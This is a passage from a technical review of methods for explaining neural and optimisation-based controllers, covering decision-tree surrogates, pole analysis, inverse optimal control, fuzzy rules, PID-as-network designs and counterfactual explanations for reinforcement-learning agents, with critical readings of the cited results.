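*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cruise control that must never hit the car in front but should stay close behind it. The computed controller is a 418-megabyte table with 300,000 lines, listing every safe action for every combination of the two cars' speeds and the distance between them. Ordinary tree learning reduces it to a decision tree with 987 nodes. Keeping only one safe action per state shrinks the tree to three nodes, but the car then slows to its minimum speed and stays there,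 which is safe but useless for staying close to the car in front.

The best tree has 11 nodes and keeps every safe action in the table. Its tests come from the equation for the distance between the cars after a time t,

d′ = d + (v_f − v_o)t + ½(a_f − a_o)t²

where v_f and a_f are the speed and acceleration of the front car, and v_o and a_o are those of the controlled car. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can. The first test calculates how close the cars would get if the controlled car sped up for one more step and then braked as well. If they would still be far enough apart, it may speed up. Another test does the same for holding its speed.

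An engineer can compare these tests with the physics, and this comparison exposed a bug in the original model of the cars. Ashok and colleagues do not describe the bug, so it is hard to judge whether other checks would have caught it. An expert also had to supply the form of the tests for the 11-node tree.

Such a tree reproduces the whole table instead of generalising from samples, so its action fidelity is perfect and the table's safety guarantee also applies to the tree. But the tree must include every rare case. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. The user chooses a number ε, and the software looks for a small tree whose expected result, from the starting state, is within ε of the best possible. It drops states that the controller never reaches or where the choice doesn't matter, prunes the tree, and checks the result against the model.

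In one example, a robot must cross a hillside grid to make a repair. It avoids obstacles but has a 10% chance of sliding south at every move. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduces it to 21 without any loss, and allowing the chance of success to fall by 0.001 reduces it to five. A person can easily read the five-node tree as "go up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down."

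With ε at 0.01, 30 of the 38 test problems had trees of at most 15 nodes, and 18 had a single node. In one problem about computers sharing a resource, the tree shrank from 171,373 nodes to one because every choice the controller could make led to success. That result is useful, but it describes the problem more than the controller. The method of Kinská and colleagues also relies on a model with finitely many states that a computer can check exhaustively. No such model exists for a plasma or a compressed-air network, so engineers have to rely on simulated runs.

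### Deploying the surrogate or explaining the network

An engineer who replaces the network with a surrogate needs the surrogate to control the plant well, but it does not have to act like the network. In the decision problem with the exit, the controller that always goes right would be a fine replacement for the best controller, even though it goes the opposite way almost everywhere and so would be a false description of it. The controller that always goes left describes the best controller nearly correctly, but it would be worthless as a replacement.

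Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, make this distinction part of their method, which fits a linear controller to a network. They derive a lower limit on the surrogate's return relative to the network's:

J_I − J_E ≥ A − γ/(2(1 − γ)³) · D²

J_I and J_E are the returns of the surrogate and the network (J now means return, not cost). A is the expected gain or loss from the surrogate's actions, as judged by the network's own value estimates. D is the largest difference between the two controllers' action probabilities, and γ is the discount factor. The fitting procedure improves A and reduces a version of D at the same time. Dispoto and colleagues say that an explanation should be the linear controller most like the network, even if another linear controller would have a higher return. The formula is more useful as a guide to what to optimise than as a guarantee.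 With γ at 0.99, the factor in front of D² is about 495,000, so even a small difference between the controllers makes the limit meaningless.

VIPER is better suited to replacing a network than to explaining it. After the first round, it collects states from the tree's own runs, which are the states that matter if the tree takes over. To explain the network, the tree must agree with it in the states that the network visits and in any unusual states someone wants to ask about. Tuning a surrogate for return, as Cyranka and colleagues did with their formulas, can improve it as a controller while moving its behavior further from the network's, which may make it a worse explanation.

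A proof about a surrogate applies to the network only if the two agree in every state that the proof covers. The missed ball in simplified Pong was a fault in the tree but not in the original network, so an engineer who used the tree to explain the network would have blamed the network for an error it never made. The network may also have had faults that the tree lacked. This problem disappears if the tree itself controls the paddle, because the engineer has then checked the controller in use.

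To answer a question about a single command, the surrogate needs only action fidelity in and around the state where the command was given, which can be measured without running the plant. A question about the whole run, such as why a rod settles slightly off centre, also requires closed-loop fidelity. To measure that, an analyst can start the network and the surrogate from the same states, with the same disturbances, and compare their paths and commands as well as their returns. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree would pass a test based on return but fail one based on how smooth its pushes are.

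Many of the tasks that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues studied are roughly symmetric, so a rule that works on one side should also work on the other when mirrored. This gave them another use for an explanatory surrogate. They mirrored rules from it and let them override the network in the matching states. On HalfCheetah, 14% of the mirrored rules raised the network's return, by at most 2.9%. Each success shows that the network was doing worse than it could in those states, but not that the original rule described the network correctly, since a mirrored rule could help just because it is a good rule.

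## Can a controller be explained in the terms control engineers use?

Control engineers usually describe a controller by how the closed loop behaves near its target, rather than by what it does in every state. Most plants are almost linear there, so doubling the disturbance roughly doubles the response. A few numbers can then describe how fast an error dies away, whether it oscillates, and how much delay the loop can tolerate. An engineer who can compute the same numbers for a network can compare it directly with a conventional design.

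### Linearising the network and the plant together

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, did this for networks that bring a simulated quadcopter to a hover. Suppose the plant follows dx/dt = f(x, u) and the network sets u = N(x). A small deviation δ from the target then changes at the rate

dδ/dt = (A + BG)δ

Here A describes how the plant would drift if the command stayed fixed, B describes how strongly the command moves the plant, and G describes how strongly the network changes its command when a reading changes. The entries of G are the network's gains. They are the gradients that some saliency maps use, taken at the target, and the software used to train networks computes them automatically. Unlike a saliency map, this analysis also includes the plant's behavior, through A and B.

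Engineers call the eigenvalues of A + BG the poles of the closed loop. A pole α + βi contributes a term that grows or shrinks as e^(αt) and oscillates β/2π times per second. If α is negative for every pole, a small deviation shrinks to zero. The poles for the angle of the one-metre rod under the rule u = k₁θ + k₂ω are the solutions of λ² + k₂λ + k₁ − g = 0.

| Rule | Poles | A small lean | Longest tolerable delay |
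|---|---|---|---|
| u = 9θ + 2ω | 0.35 and −2.35 | Doubles about every 2 seconds | None, already unstable |
| u = 11θ + 2ω | −1 ± 0.44i | Halves every 0.7 seconds, hardly swinging | 0.18 seconds |
| u = 20θ + 2ω | −1 ± 3.03i | Halves every 0.7 seconds, swinging every 2.1 seconds | 0.10 seconds |

LIME would give the first two rules almost the same explanation, but the first has a positive pole, which means it drops the rod. The last column follows the method of Izzo and colleagues, who feed the network a reading that is τ seconds old and increase τ until a pole reaches the border between decay and growth. The strongest rule tolerates the least delay, which matters if it will run on a slow computer.

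Poles describe how the loop settles by itself. The loop's response to an outside signal, such as a new target position for the cart, also depends on numbers called zeros. If the rule for the rod includes the cart's position and speed, the cart's response to a new target has a zero at +√(g/ℓ), or 3.13. A single positive zero means that the cart first moves in the wrong direction. No choice of gains can move this zero, because it comes from the plant. So when the cart is too far right, any controller that keeps the rod up must first push the cart further right.

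A network can also imitate a good controller closely and still leave the closed loop with an unstable pole. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) trained networks to copy the optimal control of a simulated plant based on a simplified fluid flow equation. A surprisingly large share of the networks failed to stabilise the plant even though they were accurate on test data. One followed the optimal path closely until about time 15, then became unstable.

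Their remedy builds the engineer's description into the network. Apart from a constant and a smooth cap on the command, one of their designs is

u = −K(x − x*) + N(x) − N(x*)

where x* is the target state. The gains K come from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical design that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. Subtracting N(x*) ensures that the plant can rest at the target. In simulations, these networks reliably stabilised the plant and stayed close to optimal. An engineer can read K directly, but K is not quite the controller's gain, because N adds a gradient of its own. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues report that the difference is usually small.

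All these numbers hold only near the target, where the network is least needed. Further away, LQR control becomes suboptimal and may not stabilise the plant, which is why a network is used. The linear description also applies only to the network, not to the controller it imitates. The ideal quadcopter control jumps at the target and so has no linear approximation there, whereas the networks have one because Izzo and colleagues deliberately built them from smooth functions.

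### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Gains and poles don't answer the question of what a controller is trying to do. Porcari and colleagues approach it through inverse optimal control. Ordinary optimal control starts from a cost, such as

J = Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)

and finds the controller that minimises it. The matrix Q sets the price of errors in the state, and R sets the price of effort. Inverse optimal control starts from recorded behaviour and looks for the Q and R that would make it optimal.

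The method first collects many short closed-loop runs from different starting states. If the engineer has no model of the plant, they can fit a linear one to the same data. An optimiser then searches for the Q and R whose LQR controller comes closest to the recorded runs when started from the same states. Porcari and colleagues compare this with LIME, which gives only the coefficients of its simple model, whereas an engineer can convert a linear model into poles and zeros or, with this method, into a cost function.

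They tested the method on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller uses a model of the plant to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again. MPC designers write the cost function explicitly, so the researchers could check the recovered weights against the true ones. On a simple plant with two state variables, the true weights were 0.3 and 0.1. From 30 runs of an MPC that planned ten steps ahead, the method recovered 0.265 and 0.112.

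With an MPC that planned only five steps ahead, the recovered weights on the two errors fell to 0.014 and 0.041, although its stated cost was the same. The recovered weights on effort stayed near 1. The shorter plan leaves out later errors, so this controller corrects more gently and, over a run of 30 steps, behaves as if errors hardly mattered. LQR runs computed with the recovered weights matched the MPC's runs more closely than those computed with the stated weights. Explaining the controller by its stated cost would therefore misdescribe it, even about which variable matters more. The reversed order of the weights should be interpreted cautiously, though, because Q also contains a term for the product of the two errors, and at −0.02 that term is about as large in magnitude as the weights.

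A neural controller's behaviour could differ from its reward in the same way, for example if training stops early or discounts later rewards heavily. That makes the method attractive for networks, and it can be applied to them because it needs only recorded runs, not an MPC. However, Porcari and colleagues did not test it on a neural controller.

The second example, a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, shows that a recovered cost can be hard to interpret. The MPC's cost put a weight of 1,000 on the angle θ and 100 on its rate of change ω. Around the upright position, the method recovered weights of 11.7 and 28.3, plus a cross term of 18.2. These give a cost of almost exactly (3.4θ + 5.3ω)², which is zero whenever the pendulum moves back toward upright at 0.64 times its angle per second. The controller therefore acts as if its objective were to return at that rate, which is hard to see from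 the two separate weights.

When the researchers ruled out cross terms, the upright weights became 63.9 and 49.0, and the fit got worse. The weight on the angle changed more than fivefold with the assumed form of the cost. Around the horizontal position, the weights without cross terms were 29.1 and 19.6. The researchers conclude that the controller uses effort more freely when the pendulum is upright, since holding it horizontal takes more torque. This explanation is doubtful, because the MPC's cost penalizes only torque beyond what holds the pendulum in place. Also, with cross terms allowed, the weight on the angle was slightly higher at horizontal (12.9) than upright.

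Several cost functions can explain the same behaviour even when their form is fixed. If one pair of Q and R fits, scaling both by the same positive factor fits equally well, so only the relative weights on errors and effort are meaningful. The method also requires a positive weight on effort. The reward for the EXL-50U plasma controller had no voltage term, but the method would have to give voltage a positive weight. A recovered cost function therefore summarises behaviour near one operating point and can't be used to determine what the designers rewarded.

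### Fuzzy rules refined on the plant

Yin and colleagues also fit a simple model around a chosen state, but they write it as fuzzy rules, a format control engineers have used since the 1980s. The condition of a fuzzy rule, such as "the lean is positive and the rod is turning slowly", can hold to any degree between 0 and 1. Each rule has its own linear formula for the command. The model averages the formulas, weighting each by the degree to which its condition holds, so it moves smoothly from one set of gains to another.

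To explain the controller's behaviour from a given starting state, their explainable control framework trains the rules in three steps. The first matches the controller's commands near that state. A run soon leaves this neighbourhood, so the second step adds commands from the full range of states. The third simulates the plant under the rules and under the controller, and adjusts the rules to bring the two responses together while still matching the local commands. It aims directly at closed-loop fidelity. For a rod on a cart, the average errors over 50 starting states were:

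| Rules | Error in the command | Error in the angle over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the full range of states | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| After the first local step | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| After the second | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| After the third | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

The first local step cut the error in the command to a twentieth, yet the plant's response was slightly worse than under the global rules. The second step made the local commands less accurate but the response about seven times better. This is good evidence that a local fit to commands can be a poor explanation of a run. The benefit of simulating the plant is less certain, because the third step also kept training on local commands, which could account for some of the improvement. The controller was also itself a set of fuzzy rules, which made the task unusually favourable.

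Yin and colleagues compared their method with others on a neural controller that steers a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, around three obstacles. They replaced the controller's 14 inputs with five that a person can follow: the robot's speed, the distance and direction of the target, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. They then explained the absolute difference between the two wheel speeds in 100 small regions on each of four maps.

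One of their scores is the correlation between the importance assigned to each input and its estimated effect on the command. The fuzzy rules averaged 0.61 to 0.67 on the four maps, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for SHAP and 0.45 to 0.52 for LIME. On one map, the rules led SHAP by only 0.02, while scores varied by about 0.15 between regions. The rules also accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in the command, against 24% to 29% for LIME's linear model, though a blend of many linear formulas should fit better than one.

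All of these scores compare commands, and the researchers did not report driving the robot under the rules. They therefore tested the framework's most distinctive step only on the pendulum, where the controller was not a network. Because they ignored the sign of the wheel-speed difference, an engineer can learn from the rules how sharply the robot will turn but not in which direction.

### Controllers that optimise while they run

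A model predictive controller can act on a forecast. If a greenhouse is at 22 °C and must stay below 25 °C, the controller may start cooling now because the forecast sun would otherwise bring the temperature to 28 °C in three steps. An explanation based only on present readings would miss this reason. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) look for the reason in the optimisation problem that the controller solves at each step.

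Solving such a problem also yields a multiplier for each limit, which is the rate at which the cost falls as that limit is relaxed. Suppose a greenhouse must be at least 18 °C and would be 15 °C without heating, and that raising its temperature by u degrees has a cost of u². The best choice is u = 3, with a cost of 9. Lowering the limit by 0.1 degrees would reduce the cost by about 0.6, so the multiplier is 6. If the greenhouse would be at 20 °C without heating, the multiplier is zero and the limit cannot be the reason for any heating. Multipliers therefore identify which limits influence the plan, including limits that the system would reach only hours later.

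The method combines the multipliers with two other kinds of evidence. One is a graph of physical influences, drawn from the plant's equations, with links such as "sunlight raises temperature". The other is a set of delayed patterns that an algorithm finds in months of records, such as heating that follows a drop in outdoor temperature two hours earlier. The method then checks five possible reasons in a fixed order:

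1. A limit is active.
2. Most alternative actions are infeasible.
3. The action prevents a predicted violation.
4. It saves money.
5. It matches past patterns.

The first reason with enough support becomes the main explanation. To confirm that a limit matters, the method removes it, solves the problem again and checks whether the new plan exceeds that limit. A language model turns the result into text.

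Naagarajan and colleagues scored explanations from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched human-written reference answers. They used a simulated greenhouse, data from a building, and a standard chemical-plant benchmark.

| Method | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Causal Abduction | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Without the physical graph | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
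| Without past patterns | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| Without multipliers | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |
| Inverse optimal control | 0.354 | 0.316 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| SHAP | 0.304 | 0.206 | 0.308 |

The full method beat LIME by 54% in the greenhouse but by only 14% in the chemical plant. Every source of evidence was essential in the greenhouse and the building, but in the chemical plant no single source made much difference, and leaving out past patterns even helped slightly. The paper still calls every source essential. The greenhouse result for multipliers is also puzzling, because the controller there enforces its comfort limits through penalties, which have no multipliers. The method handles those limits by removing one and solving again, so the test that left out multipliers may have switched off that step too.

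With thresholds tuned to each site, the scores rose to 0.894 for the building and 0.880 for the chemical plant. Even so, the method sometimes describes an action that prepares for the future as a reaction to the present, which is the mistake it was designed to avoid. The paper reports error rates as high as 45% for this mistake in the greenhouse. Its showcase explanation also wrongly describes 18 °C as a safety limit. The greenhouse model sets the safety limit at 14 °C and uses 18 °C as the edge of the comfort range.

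None of these controllers is a neural network, and Naagarajan and colleagues leave learned controllers to future work. A trained network does not solve an optimisation problem when it runs, so it produces no multipliers. The physical graph would apply unchanged to a learned controller because it describes the plant. An analyst could also simulate the plant without the action to see which limit the plant would break.

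Multipliers could still help with networks trained to imitate an optimal controller, like those of Izzo and of Nakamura-Zimmerer. Engineers can solve the original control problem for a given state and read its multipliers. These would explain why the action was a good one, but they would explain the network's choice only if its command matched the optimal one and kept matching when the engineers changed the limit. A network that never received the limit as an input would fail the second test.

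### Networks whose weights are gains

The most direct way to explain a network in engineering terms is to build it so that its weights are the terms. Most industrial feedback loops use a PID controller, which adds up three responses to the error e, the difference between the target and the measurement:

uₜ = Kₚeₜ + KᵢIₜ + K_d(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)/Δ

where Iₜ is the accumulated error and Δ the time between steps. Kₚ sets the response to the present error and K_d the response to its rate of change. Kᵢ removes lasting offsets, a simple case of what engineers call the internal model principle.

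Félix-Arredondo and colleagues (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, start from the known fact that this formula is a small recurrent network, a network with memory. Its memory holds two numbers, the accumulated error and the last error. Three weights turn the memory and the new error into a command:

uₜ = c₁Iₜ₋₁ + c₂eₜ₋₁ + c₀eₜ

The gains follow exactly from the weights: Kᵢ = c₁, K_d = −Δc₂ and Kₚ = c₀ − Δc₁ + c₂. In simulations of eight classical plants, the network and the PID controller behaved identically up to rounding error.

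Even here, an engineer should convert the weights to gains before interpreting them. With Δ = 0.02 seconds and gains Kₚ = 20, Kᵢ = 5 and K_d = 2, the weights are c₁ = 5, c₂ = −100 and c₀ = 120.1. The two large weights mostly cancel, so anyone who read 120.1 as the proportional gain would overestimate it sixfold.

A standard LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, can't reproduce a PID controller exactly over unlimited time. The LSTM's output has a fixed maximum, but the accumulated error that a PID controller responds to can grow without limit. This matters less in practice because motors and valves have limits too.

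Félix-Arredondo and colleagues also trained the three weights without a PID controller to copy. Training minimized the squared errors after a single step plus the squared command, averaged over a fixed spread of starting states. If the command affects the next state linearly and the starting states are varied enough, this average has one minimum, and training reaches it from any starting weights. The resulting gains are the best for one step but carry no guarantee for a whole run. On one nonlinear plant, the trained controller was stable near its target but diverged for 0.52% of random starting states.

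The researchers then added a small network to the PID formula to test the effect of extra capacity. The combined controller has 118 parameters, five of them in the PID part. Starting from a PID controller tuned by a very large search, it lowered the tracking cost by 3.5%, 3.5% and 1.9% on three families of simulated plants. Starting from untuned gains, it missed the researchers' target of a 5% improvement in every family, and in two it did worse than the tuned PID controller.

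The added network makes the PID gains harder to interpret. In two of the three families, the network's average output was at least as large as the average command that reached the plant, so the PID gains alone would describe the controller poorly. The split between the PID terms and the network is also partly a matter of convention. For one example plant, two ways of writing the same controller gave Kₚ values of 0.50 and 0.36. Linearising the whole controller at its target gives 0.50 in both cases, because the gradient of the command does not depend on how the formula is divided.

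## How can one find out what would have happened had the controller acted otherwise?

Gains, cost functions and rules describe how a controller behaves in general. After a failure, an investigator asks about one run, for example whether the plasma would have stayed clear of the wall if the network had driven more current through the coils a moment earlier. Researchers call the answer a counterfactual explanation. The term has a second meaning, the smallest change to a state that would have changed the controller's action.

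Suppose a pendulum controller can only push left or right at full strength, and pushes right whenever 20θ + 2ω is positive. The rod leans 2 degrees to the right and isn't turning, so the controller pushes right. It would have pushed left if the rod had been turning left at more than 20 degrees per second. Anyone with the controller's formula can work out this altered-state counterfactual. In a replay, the question is where the rod would have been half a second later had the controller pushed left instead. The answer also depends on the plant and on any draught at the time.

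### The smallest change to the state

With a handful of inputs, an ordinary optimiser can find the altered state. It looks for the state σ′ that minimises

λ(M(σ′) − a′)² + distance(σ, σ′)

where σ is the recorded state, M is the controller and a′ is the action the user asks about. The first term penalises states that don't produce a′, the second keeps the change small, and λ sets the balance between them. If the command is continuous, the user must also say how big a difference counts, because almost any change to a reading alters a voltage slightly.

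On images, this search tends to find faint noise that flips the action but means nothing to a person. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) instead had a network generate the altered image, for agents that play Atari games (*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*). *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, lists this as the first method for generating counterfactuals for such agents.

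One network compresses the game image into 16 numbers and is trained to leave out information that would reveal the agent's action. A generator then rebuilds the image from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities, so it has to use the probabilities to draw the parts of the image related to the action. To produce a counterfactual image, the method changes a compressed version of the agent's internal activity just enough to favour the new action, then passes the resulting probabilities to the generator.

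In one of Olson and colleagues' counterfactual images of Space Invaders, removing an enemy changed the agent's action from "move left and shoot" to "move right". They also trained an agent that could not see its own ship, and the ship never moved in that agent's counterfactual images. Thirty people rated the realism of images from 1 to 6. The counterfactual images averaged 4.00, real game images 4.97, and images from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. Some counterfactual images were impossible, including one with two submarines in a game that only ever has one.

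Driving is closer to physical control. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that drive a simulated car from overhead pictures, choosing among five actions such as "faster" and "left". The researchers trained a small student network to imitate each network from a list of the vehicles' positions and speeds. They ran the search described above on the student and turned the altered list back into pictures, so they didn't have to generate images from scratch. Because the student only imitates the original network, they then checked that the original also changed its action.

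Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, went back to generating images, but with a saliency map to guide the generator. Training penalises changes to pixels that the map marks as unimportant. For a highway driver trained with the DQN algorithm, the two papers report these results, including GANterfactual-RL, an earlier image generator from another group:

| Method | Altered images that produced the intended action | Pixels changed |
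|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GANterfactual-RL | 73.9% | 79.5% |
| Student network (2023) | 87.4% | 1.8% |
| SAFE-RL (2024) | 100% | 57.9% |

The student-network method makes by far the smallest changes, but its success depends heavily on λ. For another highway driver, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.1 cut the success rate from 97% to 22%. SAFE-RL's success rate was lower in Space Invaders and Ms Pacman, at 39% to 57%.

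When the DQN driver was accelerating, SAFE-RL got it to choose "left" by blocking the lanes ahead and to the right, and "slower" by surrounding the car on all sides. Samadi and colleagues read too much into these sensible changes when they take them as a sign that the policy is rational. A car that slows down in one blocked scene may not slow down in every such scene, or early enough.

### Can the plant get there?

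In SAFE-RL's counterfactuals, the blocking cars appear from nowhere. The formula that the 2023 method minimises doesn't keep a vehicle in its lane or make its position across successive pictures match its speed, although the method is supposed to guarantee plausible states by moving existing vehicles instead of painting new ones.

In a closed loop, a physically possible state can still never occur, because the controller's actions keep the plant from reaching it. For example, the rod can be 2 degrees to the right and turning left at 20 degrees per second only if it's recovering from a larger lean. If this controller always prevents a lean that large, the counterfactual is true but describes a situation that won't arise.

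*RACCER* (2023) searches for counterfactuals only among states that the agent can reach by acting. In two small grid games, its counterfactuals were easier to reach than those of earlier methods and gave the desired outcome more often. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes RACCER's two main criteria: the altered state should be few actions away, and the policy should be likely to take the path to it. A newer variant, RACCER-Rewind, goes back several steps and looks for different past actions that would have led to a different decision now, which is close to a replay.

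Counting the actions needed to reach a state is a better measure of distance in a grid game than in a fast machine. For the TCV tokamak controller, a state 100 actions away is only a hundredth of a second away. Several states are usually reachable, and the most helpful one may depend on what the user already believes.

### Replaying a run

A replay needs a structural causal model. Such a model gives each variable an equation in terms of its direct causes and a random term, and nothing else in the model affects the random terms. The equations for a closed loop already have this form, with the disturbance as the random term. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, set out Pearl's three steps for using one:

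1. Abduction: infer the random terms from what happened.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question with the alternative.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that follows, with the random terms from the first step.

Suppose a plant's next state is the sum of its current state s, the action a and a disturbance, and the policy is a = −0.5s. The logged states are 2, 1.5 and 0.95. The first action was −1, which alone would have brought the state to 1, so the disturbance was 0.5. The second action was −0.75, which alone would have brought the state to 0.75, so the disturbance was 0.2.

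If the first action had been −2, the first new state would have been 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5. The policy would have responded to that state with −0.25, so the second new state would have been 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45.

| Calculation | State after one step | State after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| First action −2, policy reacts | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| First action −2, logged second action repeated | 0.5 | −0.05 |
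| First action −2, disturbances set to zero | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows a common mistake. It repeats the logged second action of −0.75, as if the controller would have issued the same command whatever the state. The result, −0.05, has the wrong sign. The stronger first action lowers the next state by 1. Feedback would then halve that difference, but repeating the logged action preserves all of it. The mistake is worse in an unstable plant. When the logged pushes are replayed without feedback, a small difference in the angle of the one-metre rod grows more than tenfold in a second.

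The last row is a forecast rather than a counterfactual. If the disturbances average zero, it gives the average result of starting at 2 and choosing −2, but it leaves out the two upward disturbances that occurred in this run.

### When chance is part of the plant

The replay assumed that the disturbance would have been the same whatever the controller did. Data can't confirm this, because an experimenter can try both actions many times but never both at the same moment. Suppose the first disturbance is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, and that in a different plant, choosing −2 instead of −1 reverses the disturbance's sign. Each action still leads to the same distribution of results, so no experiment could tell this plant from the original, but the first counterfactual state would be −0.5 instead of 0.5.

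For a draught on a rod, physics supports the usual assumption, because the air doesn't depend on which way the cart is about to move. The trouble is greater when the model only gives probabilities for a list of possible outcomes, with no physical account of the chance involved. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
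| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When outcome 2 has happened, the probabilities in the table don't determine what would have happened under the alternative. Suppose the plant draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcomes occupy stretches of that range in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Since outcome 2 happened, the number lay between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative, that stretch belongs to outcome 3, so outcome 3 would have happened. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same stretch belongs to outcome 4, so outcome 4 would have happened. Both orders match every probability in the table.

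The answer 3 seems odd, because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Under this condition, a different outcome could have happened only if switching actions multiplies its probability by more than it multiplies the observed outcome's.

Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It produces an outcome by

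Y = the j with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of outcome j and each gⱼ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. This reproduces the given probabilities exactly. For the counterfactual, one draws values of g that are consistent with the observed outcome, keeps them fixed, and switches to the alternative's probabilities. In the example, outcome 2 would have happened again with probability 0.77 and outcome 4 with probability 0.23.

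Those two numbers depend on the assumption as much as on the data. Oberst and Sontag know of no other model that satisfies their condition and can represent any set of discrete probabilities, but they haven't proved that none exists. Their method also needs a finite list of states, so it does not apply directly to a plant described by voltages and angles.

### Searching for actions that would have done better

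Sometimes the investigator has no particular alternative in mind and wants to know which small change would have improved the run. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, address this for continuous commands such as insulin doses. They measure how far a new sequence of actions a′ departs from the recorded sequence a by

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

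where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They then train a new policy to maximise the return minus λD, starting from the same states as the recorded runs. In their main example, a patient's recorded hour of glucose control had a return of 12.8. The new doses raised it to 13.7 with a D of 1.13, which over 20 doses is an average change of about 6% per dose.

For the full test, they used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. They trained on 18 one-hour stretches and tested on another 18, with ten attempts at each and seven repetitions of the whole experiment. For comparison, they reran the original policy. They counted a new sequence as better than the rerun if its extra return outweighed its extra departure from the recorded doses. Among the stretches where both methods improved the return, the new sequence was better in 67% of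 cases with one simulated patient and 86% with three. When the policy had to give a fixed dose whenever glucose fell below 100 mg/dL, the figures were 52% and 65%.

*Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), Dong's AIhub summary, reports better alternatives in "over 50–80%" of test cases across this task and a simulated moon landing. In the landing task, the method improved on 81% of the recorded runs in one setting, but on only 31% when the engines had to stay off at low sideways speeds.

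These results are better evidence about policies than about particular runs. Dong and colleagues present their method's not needing a causal model as an advantage, but without one it can't repeat the disturbances from the recorded run. Each attempt starts from the recorded state and then meets different random disturbances, so it can turn out better or worse by chance. In the landing task, rerunning the original policy beat 61% of the recorded runs.

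In the small plant above, for example, fresh disturbances of 0.1 and −0.3 take the state from 2 to 1.1 and then to 0.25 under the original policy, well below the logged 0.95, although the policy's rule hasn't changed. Anyone who picks the best of ten such runs will tend to pick one with favourable disturbances. A doctor reviewing a real patient's bad night would want the meals and exercise to be the same in the actual night and the simulated alternative.

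### One cause behind many runs

An engineer may want to know what usually makes a policy fail more than what happened in one run. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adds a small random shift to each of the controller's actions and records the effect on the return. It then trains a much simpler causal model to respond to the shifts in the same way as the full closed loop. This model has a single cause, Z, which affects the return linearly. Z is a sum of contributions from every state and action variable at every moment, so a person can read it as heatmaps. A second set of heatmaps shows the effect of each shift on Z.

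They tested this on a pendulum that must swing up and balance. Each run lasted 200 steps, with shifts in the first 75 and the return counted over the rest. They simulated 100 runs for each of 100,000 patterns of shifts, or 10 million runs per policy.

The heatmaps showed that one policy did better when it swung the pendulum up clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetric. Average returns from the two sides confirmed this. For another policy, the heatmaps indicated that more negative torque late in the shifted period would help. The recorded runs showed that this was because the policy often let the pendulum tip over the top in the positive direction and had to take it all the way round again.

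Kekić and colleagues also studied a simulated table-tennis robot. The robot tended to return the ball well when it swung its arm back before the ball arrived and then forward, and poorly when it swung forward too early. Balls near the outer edge of the table or bouncing close to the net were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this, since more of them passed above the racket or on its outer side.

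In Déletang and colleagues' grid worlds, the analyst had to think of the right hypothesis before testing it. Here the method revealed the clockwise bias without anyone having suspected it. However, simulating the table-tennis data took about 3,400 processor-core hours, and a single cause may be too crude an explanation for a controller that fails in several unrelated ways.

Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact summary of this kind is unique, apart from its scale and zero point, if noise and shifts are simply added to the variables. But the proof requires shifts of every possible size. They conjecture that when the shifts cover only a limited range, infinitely many other summaries can satisfy the training objective equally well.

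### Sufficient and necessary causes of a crash

The surroundings may also have contributed to a failure. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated car that a neural controller steers along a track with obstacles. A sufficient explanation of a crash is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces it on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full track prevents the crash.

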